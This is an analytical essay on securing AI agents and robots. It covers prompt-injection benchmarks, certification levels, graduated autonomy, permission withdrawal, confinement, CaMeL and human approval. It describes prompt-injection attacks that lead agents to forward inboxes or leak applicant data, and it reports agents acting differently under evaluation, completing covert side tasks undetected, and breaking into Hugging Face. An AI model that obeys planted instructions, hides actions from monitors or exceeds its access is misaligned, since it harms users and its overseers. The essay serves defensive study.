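A system card is the report an AI developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Prompt-injection scores in these cards are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt. When VentureBeat compared three leading developers in early 2026, only Anthropic had published how attack success rates change between 1 and 200 attempts. The same article describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which sells testing tools. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first, and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns of conversation.

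Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This is a strong result if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked. But if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

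The choice of test also matters. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises the card for putting such setbacks under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve on one test and do worse than a predecessor on another.

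Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. That comparison helps someone choose between Claude models, but an owner deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices on its own needs to know how often attacks succeed against agents with similar tools when attackers can keep trying.

### Levels based on the attacker

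PAS 11281 is not the only standard that asks how strong an attacker a product should resist. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories, has four security levels:

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
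| 3 | Sophisticated attack, with moderate resources and motivation and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack, with extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and high motivation |

A factory owner divides the plant into zones and sets a target security level for each, so a robot that handles molten metal can have a higher target than one that stacks boxes. Each level has a list of technical requirements. From level 2 up, for example, a component must identify each human user individually, and from level 3 up it must support login with more than one proof of identity.

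A certifier can confirm that a robot has every level 3 feature, but the robot can still contain a programming mistake that a level 2 attacker would find. The standard also distinguishes the level a component is capable of from the level the owner achieves with it. A factory that connects a level 3 robot to a badly protected office network may achieve much less than level 3.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smartcards and firewalls, relies more on attempts to break in. It is best known for its evaluation assurance levels, which run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. As part of the evaluation, they search for weaknesses and score what each attack would require, using much the same factors as car makers do in threat analysis, including time, expertise and equipment. An attacker with "basic" potential could carry out an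 attack that scores 0 to 9 points. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24).

The following example scores an invented attack on a delivery robot, before and after someone releases a tool that does part of the work.

| Factor | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month (4) | One week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
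| Knowledge of the robot | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Access to the robot | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) |
| Total | 15, moderate | 9, basic |

A robot with this weakness could correctly be certified as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers, because the attack was beyond them. Once the tool is released, a basic attacker can defeat the same robot, although nobody has changed it. The certificate also covers only a stated version and configuration, and it relies on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. A maker that updates its robots' software every fortnight would soon be selling a version the evaluators never examined.

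These scales suit products with stable designs better than AI agents. Writing a successful prompt injection may take no special equipment and little training, as the competitions showed, so many agents would probably fail at a low level. A developer could still use the idea by stating the attackers' resources and knowledge along with the result. For example, it could report that five outside teams, each with two weeks and full knowledge of the defences, all failed to break the system. Others could then check that claim and try to overturn it.

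### HAWK and the ageing of evidence

Digital signatures let a machine check who sent it a message, such as whether a software update came from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for signatures that would resist future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK's designers as an international team that included researchers from Leiden and the Dutch mathematics institute CWI. Outside cryptographers had examined HAWK for two years, through two rounds of review, when a much better attack appeared.

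On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly helped to manage the project.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it against the scheme, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. In assurance-case terms, the reviewers had known of a possible defeater and left it open. Claude found such a symmetry, although one of its agents rejected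 the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The review process had exposed the weakness before anyone was using HAWK to protect real systems.

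Suppose a robot maker had adopted HAWK-256 early and tested its robots with thousands of forged updates. The robots would have refused them all, and would refuse the same ones today. The test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the claim that only the maker can approve software. The maker would have learned this from a cryptography announcement, because nothing in its own records would show it.

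Evidence does not always become outdated this quickly. In the same project, Claude made the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10, and even the improved attack on it is far from practical. AES has a safety margin that can absorb an improvement of this size. Claude found the result in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. If AI produces attacks faster than people can check them, owners may have to decide what to do about a reported weakness before anyone has confirmed it.

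### When safety rests on limited ability

A developer can also argue that a system is acceptable because it isn't capable of serious harm. This argument applies mostly to unsanctioned actions, since an outsider who hijacks an agent can add his own skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses it to help argue that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

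Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of that case on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

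The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

METR has previously accepted a conclusion while doubting the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic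 risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Limited ability can be good evidence for a particular model and is easier to test than good intentions, but that evidence doesn't carry over to a more capable successor. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, seven weeks before METR published its October review. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as among the most capable models the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but the result weakens the claim about covert capabilities on which METR's agreement largely depended.

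## How can permission rise and fall as the evidence changes?

Evidence of security can weaken overnight, as it did for HAWK, but a permission stays the same until somebody changes it. Graduated autonomy gives the owner of a system a procedure for changing it:

1. Start the system on a narrow task, with little access and close supervision.
2. Collect evidence of how well it works and how well it resists attack.
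3. Widen one limit, such as the places it may go or the need for approval, if the evidence supports this.
4. Keep monitoring, because the system, its surroundings and its attackers all change.
5. Take back some or all of the new freedom if the evidence weakens.

For example, an operator could let a delivery robot use 12 road crossings with an employee's approval, then the same 12 without approval, and later all 40 on its list.

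The evidence for each step comes from the step before, but five thousand approved crossings are weak evidence of how the robot would cross without approval. Before removing the approval requirement, the operator needs to test the robot without it while people try to break in.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, worked with two American agencies and the national cyber centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand to write the fullest official guidance on this procedure for AI agents. The agencies first ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent, since dropping or simplifying a repetitive task may carry less risk than automating it.

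An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys an agent, including strong authentication, a sandbox, an analysis of likely threats, and an incident response plan that staff regularly test. The organisation should include only components it fully understands, and replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. Expiring credentials would have helped Cline, whose attacker used a publishing credential that the company had failed to cancel.

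The agencies want an agent's access and autonomy to grow in phases after deployment. They say the organisation should use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to narrow it. They also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions if it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to restore an earlier version that worked properly.

They also warn against checking a permission only once. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent that looks up account details. The agent relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

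How far an agent should be able to progress is less clear. According to the introduction, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but according to the conclusion, they should begin with such tasks. Under the introduction's wording, an agent could earn more independence but could not move on to higher-risk or sensitive tasks.

The agencies do not specify how much evidence any step requires. They acknowledge that tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and that such inconsistencies make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a bigger problem for widening permission than for withdrawing it, since one successful attack is reason enough to restrict an agent.

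On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope, and to make sure they could interrupt or halt it. This fits the second reading of the May guidance. The directorate still encouraged adoption and expected agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders.

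Graduated autonomy is hard to apply to cyber defence. An agent that summarises security alerts can do little damage, but one that disconnects infected computers could cut off a hospital's access to its records by mistake. A company could let an agent disconnect single laptops first and servers much later. But an attacker might steal data faster than staff could approve the agent's proposals, so keeping it at an early stage is also risky.

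### Licences for military machines

The idea of tying permission to accumulating evidence predates today's AI agents. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, proposed it for military systems that learn. They argued that nobody could finish testing such a system before putting it into service, because its behaviour would keep changing afterwards.

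Their alternative resembles a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles but not buses or motorcycles. An authority would license a machine for specified missions, places and ways of working with people. A reconnaissance drone might first be licensed for light winds over flat terrain. Later it could qualify for stronger winds or for terrain with obstacles, but not both at once, and finally for general use. Data from its flights would support each extension.

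Testers would score the machine's behaviour with what Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle can work without specifying the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a route is hard. Some of these checks could continue while the machine is in service, and a growing mismatch between its decisions and the standard could trigger a recall. Testers would examine the machine again after it had learned something new. If this led to a narrower licence, the operator might be able to reset the machine to its original version.

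Tate and colleagues meant the licence to cover cybersecurity as well as safety. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) lists jamming, false signals, hacking and physical harm among the threats, and suggests that the environment "might as well be an adversary". Treating the environment this way helps to find weak points, but flight records provide only weak evidence about deliberate attacks. A licence that permits more as flying hours accumulate therefore also needs evidence from attempts to break into the system.

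The comparison with drivers is also imperfect because many drones can share the same software. If attackers find a flaw in one, every drone with that software may lose its licence on the same day, whereas one driver's mistake is no reason to suspend everyone else's licence.

Tate and colleagues admitted that much was missing, including an established way to combine the evidence for separate parts into a licence for the whole system. The US Department of Defense has since adopted some of the approach. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) includes gathering evidence through repeated tests and continuing to validate a system's trustworthiness. The guidebook also acknowledges that the performance of opaque AI components remains unknown in untested situations.

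### Authority that follows the evidence

A licence review might take weeks, but an AI agent can act within a second. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026), by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, describes software that would recalculate an agent's authority whenever relevant evidence changed.

The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for, first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. The software then applies two tests to each piece of evidence:

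**evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)**

Here X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Valid evidence meets requirements such as being authentic and unexpired. Applicable evidence also comes from conditions that match the present ones. Evidence that passes both tests can support claims, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision". Under the principal's policy, the supported claims determine the agent's effective authority, which is what it may do now. Effective authority can rise or fall but never exceed the ceiling.

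Whenever effective authority changes, the software increases a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Each approved action carries the number that was current when the agent got approval. A gate checks the number just before the action takes effect and blocks it if the number is out of date.

Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000 under version 41. An $8,000 order is approved and waits in a queue. Prices then start to swing far more than they did when the agent was tested. The test results are still valid for the earlier conditions, but they don't apply to the current ones, so they no longer support the claim about safe trading. The policy cuts the limit to $1,000, and the version becomes 42. When the order reaches the gate, it is rejected because its approval belongs to version 41. The agent can request approval again, but the order now exceeds the limit. Nobody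 has altered the agent, its password or the policy, so a system that checked only for changes to those would have let the order through.

The numbers 41 and 42 come from an illustration in the paper. Shajari's actual tests used a simulated broker and lower version numbers. The main test of rising and falling authority went as follows, with a ceiling of $30,000 throughout:

| Version | Market | Does the evidence apply? | What the agent may do |
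|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Yes | Place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself |
| 2 | Unfamiliar | No | Propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve |
| 3 | Normal again | Yes | Use its earlier authority again |

In a separate test, after version 2 took effect, the gate refused an order approved under version 1, and the order never reached the broker. The software also blocked a kind of trade that the principal had never permitted, restricted the agent when someone replaced its AI model, and correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a less cautious one kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. An owner can therefore use the method to see when to reconsider a permission, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

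The central idea of graduated autonomy is to raise an agent's authority in steps from a low starting point, but the tests never did this. They covered only trading, and no scenario included an attacker. The gate also checked orders before they reached the broker, so with a real outside broker, the version could change after the gate's check but before the broker accepted the order. To prevent that, the broker's own system would have to check the version number.

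For security, the most serious limit is that the software responds only to dependencies that someone has recorded. Shajari had recorded that the trading evidence depended on market conditions, so the software could respond when they changed. He leaves the detection of unknown dependencies to future research, but these are what an attacker looks for. The delivery robot's operator, for instance, is unlikely to have recorded that the robot's update tests depended on short file names.

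### California restricts Waymo

California law gives driverless cars more independence in stages, through a series of permits. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on 28 April. In each testing phase, with and without a safety driver, manufacturers must now complete 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. They must also present a structured safety case.

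Fifty thousand miles without a failure is not much evidence, because by the rule of three it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per 16,700 miles.

The department can also take permission back. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both passenger service and testing. It did so because, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety". None of the reasons involved an attack, so the ban was a response to a safety problem rather than a security one.

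The construction closure incident happened on 5 November, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), so the department acted within six days. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing with trained specialists continues.

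The department reversed graduated autonomy by removing freeways from Waymo's permit, which returned its freeway driving to human supervision. To regain the permission, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem. Similar incidents on 18 May had already been followed by restrictions and corrections. The problem came back after Waymo returned to freeways, so the evidence for restoring the permission that time was evidently too weak.

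The California State Assembly records that Cruise lost its permits both to deploy cars and to test them without a driver. Companies sometimes restrict themselves, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access in its evaluations, but they can also lift those restrictions themselves.

A security failure would be harder to contain with a limit like Waymo's. Its cars stay off freeways because they follow Waymo's instructions, and an attacker who controlled their software could ignore the restriction. The department would then probably have to stop the whole fleet until Waymo regained control.

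### Who may judge the evidence?

Under Shajari's proposal, an agent may ask for more authority, but it can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or change the ceiling on its authority. The evidence should come from sources such as protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. They add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Good behaviour under close supervision is therefore a doubtful reason to remove that supervision.

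Shajari requires the judge to be independent of the agent, but not necessarily of the company that runs it. That may be enough for a firm that trades with its own money. It is less suitable for a robot that crosses public roads, because the company gains from the permission while pedestrians bear much of the risk.

An outside authority can still depend on the company for information. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California's DMV said Cruise did not at first show it video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

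Security failures are easier to hide than bad driving. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions that a video of the Waymo at the police traffic break went viral, but a bystander could not film the theft of a cryptographic key. An authority that wants to withdraw permission after a security failure therefore needs companies to have a duty to report such failures, including those the public could not have noticed.

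### How quickly can permission end?

Withdrawing permission takes time at three points, and the damage continues throughout:

**loss before withdrawal = loss per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to take effect)**

Suppose an attacker diverts £2,000 an hour through an agent that pays invoices. The company takes three days to notice, four hours to decide what to do, and ten minutes to cancel the agent's credentials, so it loses about £152,000. Instant cancellation would save £333, and a rule that restricted the agent without waiting for a decision would save £8,000. Noticing the theft in half the time would save £72,000. In a separate speed test, Shajari's software recalculated authority in about four millionths of a second, not counting the time needed to obtain the evidence.

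In the Drift case, the companies cancelled the stolen tokens two days after the last known theft. Credentials that expire quickly can limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the thief can't renew them.

Physical fleets can respond quickly if a way to direct them is already in place. California's new rules let emergency officials electronically request that a company's driverless cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This channel needs protection, because an attacker could forge a request to clear the cars from any street.

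### The harm of a sudden withdrawal

Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. A driverless car that loses permission to use the freeway while traveling at 65 miles an hour shouldn't stop in its lane, so it needs enough authority to reach an exit. A trading agent that loses its authority during a market crash may be unable to sell falling shares, so its owner could block new purchases but still let it sell what it holds. The six agencies recommend this kind of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail.

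The people who depend on a system also need a substitute when it is suspended. If a company has dismissed the staff who used to pay its invoices, suspending the agent may leave its suppliers unpaid. Managers will therefore hesitate to suspend it, even when the evidence supports it. To be able to withdraw permission, a company has to keep some people who can do the work, which reduces the savings from using the agent.

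Attackers can also exploit automatic withdrawal. Suppose a company's defence agent loses its powers whenever it behaves strangely. An attacker could feed it odd inputs until the rule took effect, then break into the network while the agent was restricted. The company could require two independent warning signs before restricting the agent, but a hijacked agent would then keep its powers for longer. Shajari suggests that authority should fall faster than it rises, with a waiting period to stop it from switching back and forth. That suits a trading agent, whose owner may lose little by waiting, but for a defence agent the waiting period would give the attacker more time.

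## Can confinement or human approval stand in for a secure system?

An owner who adjusts permissions as the evidence changes can still misjudge that evidence when an attack comes. The owner can prepare by assuming that someone will eventually take over the robot or AI agent, and limiting the damage in advance. Confinement limits the harm an intruder can do, and human approval lets someone refuse a dangerous act, so either could make up for weak evidence that the system resists attack. But the owner then needs evidence that the confinement holds, or that the person actually checks what they approve.

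### Limits that hold after a takeover

A penetration test usually checks whether an attacker can get control of a system. To test confinement, testers should start with that control and see how much harm they can do. The table gives a test of this kind for six common limits.

| Limit | What it denies an intruder | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Files, accounts and door codes the task doesn't need | Try to open everything the system's credentials will open |
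| Separate identity | The chance to act as the system's user or as another agent | Cancel one agent's credentials and check that only that agent loses access |
| Sandbox | The rest of the computer, and any network the owner hasn't allowed | Run hostile code inside and try to reach something outside |
| Geographic limit | Places where the machine could do more harm | Alter the software or send false position signals, then try to leave the area |
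| Separated vehicle networks | A route from the entertainment system to the brakes | Take over the entertainment system and send brake commands |
| Safe stop | Continued movement after an order to halt | Take over the main computer, then order a stop |

Separate identities matter because some agents log in as the person they work for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. If five agents share one employee's account, the company can't easily tell which agent sent a message, or block one agent without also blocking the others and the employee.

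Sandboxes also save people work, since an agent that can damage only its own workspace doesn't need approval for every command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84%. The paper adds that a sandbox keeps an agent within bounds only if the owner has configured it correctly, which OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do in their 2026 tests.

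In *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and measured whether a separate layer of software would block the resulting actions. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, payments and similar tasks while planted text is meant to divert them. Attacks that deleted files or emails succeeded 48.8% of the time without the layer and 5.0% with it. In 14 of the remaining failures (78%), the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task. If the user has asked the agent to change a scheduled payment, for example, a rule that allows such changes won't stop an attacker from making one too.

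### Barriers inside machines

A robot usually enforces a geographic limit by comparing its position with a map. This guards against navigation mistakes, but an attacker who controls the software can delete the map, and one who sends false satellite signals can make the robot calculate that it is still inside the limit. A physical barrier, such as a kerb too high for its wheels, would stop the robot in both cases.

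In cars, engineers can put the entertainment system and the brakes on separate networks and let only a few kinds of message pass between them. Attackers can then target the chip or computer that connects the networks. In the 2015 Jeep, the main entertainment processor couldn't send commands to the brakes directly. Miller and Valasek got around this by rewriting the software on a second chip that could send them, and that accepted new software without checking who had made it. A diagram of the Jeep's networks wouldn't have revealed this weakness, so engineers would have had to try crossing between the networks to find it.

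A safe stop is harder to keep simple when a vehicle cannot stop where it is. A small chip that cuts power to the motors is easy to examine and suits a delivery robot on a pavement. A car on a motorway must reach the hard shoulder first, so its backup controller needs sensors, steering and software of its own. These need protection too, and if they share parts with the main system, one attack may disable both systems.

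### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies confinement to prompt injection. It lists three properties an agent might have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to do at most two of three things in any session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should not run autonomously, and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

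Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties. The owner can remove A by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, B by running it where there is no private data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

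The rule is easy to apply, but owners can miscount an agent's properties. A buyer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, could have counted only A and B, because EchoLeak sent data out of the company through the user's browser. To show that an agent lacks property C, testers would have to look for indirect routes like this one.

An agent can also follow the rule and still harm other people. The agent that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip would probably have complied with it, because its task didn't appear to require private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes and doesn't replace least privilege.

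### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data within a single task. This lets an agent read a stranger's email and still send one of its own. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

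1. A "privileged" language model sees the request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and keeps a record that the contents are untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
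4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains hidden text that says to forward the whole inbox to a thief. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it cannot forward anything, and the program contains no step that does. The text could still make the model return the thief's address instead of Bob's, which was a flaw in the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the interpreter also records who may read each value, so a policy can stop a confidential document from going to an outsider.

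None of this requires either model to recognise an attack. That should help against attackers who adapt, since the interpreter enforces its rules whatever they write. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites attacks according to what works, got past the detector PIGuard in 28% of attempts, although PIGuard had blocked every attack on the fixed list. Of the five defences that had done well against fixed attacks on the same model, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones. Like CaMeL, it restricts what an agent can do.

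### What CaMeL costs, and where it fails

CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later studies also found that it stopped almost all attacks, but they reported a larger loss of usefulness.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents with five different models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The reduction varied widely between models. With GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while with GPT-5.5 no attack worked even without CaMeL. In a separate test of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This drop may therefore shrink as models improve, because better models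 are better at writing a complete program before seeing any data.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a worse result for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing defence. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's software to their test, so part of the gap may come from the adaptation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical task CaMeL used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

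A low attack rate means little without the task completion rate. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a simple filter that removes tools an agent seems not to need stopped every attack in its test, but cut the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of some job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent didn't obey the instruction, but copied it into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

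An attacker can also exploit choices the program already contains. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Such an agent needs a plan with many branches, such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can then lead the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website, even though the agent is following its plan correctly.

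### How often people check what they approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

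The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace manual approval. Even so, their 86% rate of letting harmful acts through is far above the 5% used in the delivery robot example for a person who approves each move. At 86%, the robot's expected loss rises from £50 a year to about £860, more than the £600 for a robot that a person only supervises.

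Human approval fails partly because of what people are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three read them carefully.

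Asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the dangerous actions. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. This worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. People may also judge better when they see the whole job. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

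### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows people moving from approval to supervision as they get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%.

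Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). A person who notices that an agent has misunderstood a task may still miss an agent quietly copying files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An owner who practises graduated autonomy therefore shouldn't assume that every approval involved a check.

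The automatic check in Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. In an outside evaluation that made ten attempts at each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, no attack succeeded against Claude models using the check, but the evaluators had developed those attacks against an older model. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that works about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Replacing the human approver with software avoids fatigue, but the owner then has to show that the software resists attack.

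The most useful evidence about a human supervisor would come from slipping dangerous requests into their normal work without warning over several months and counting how many the supervisor refuses.

### How long a takeover needs

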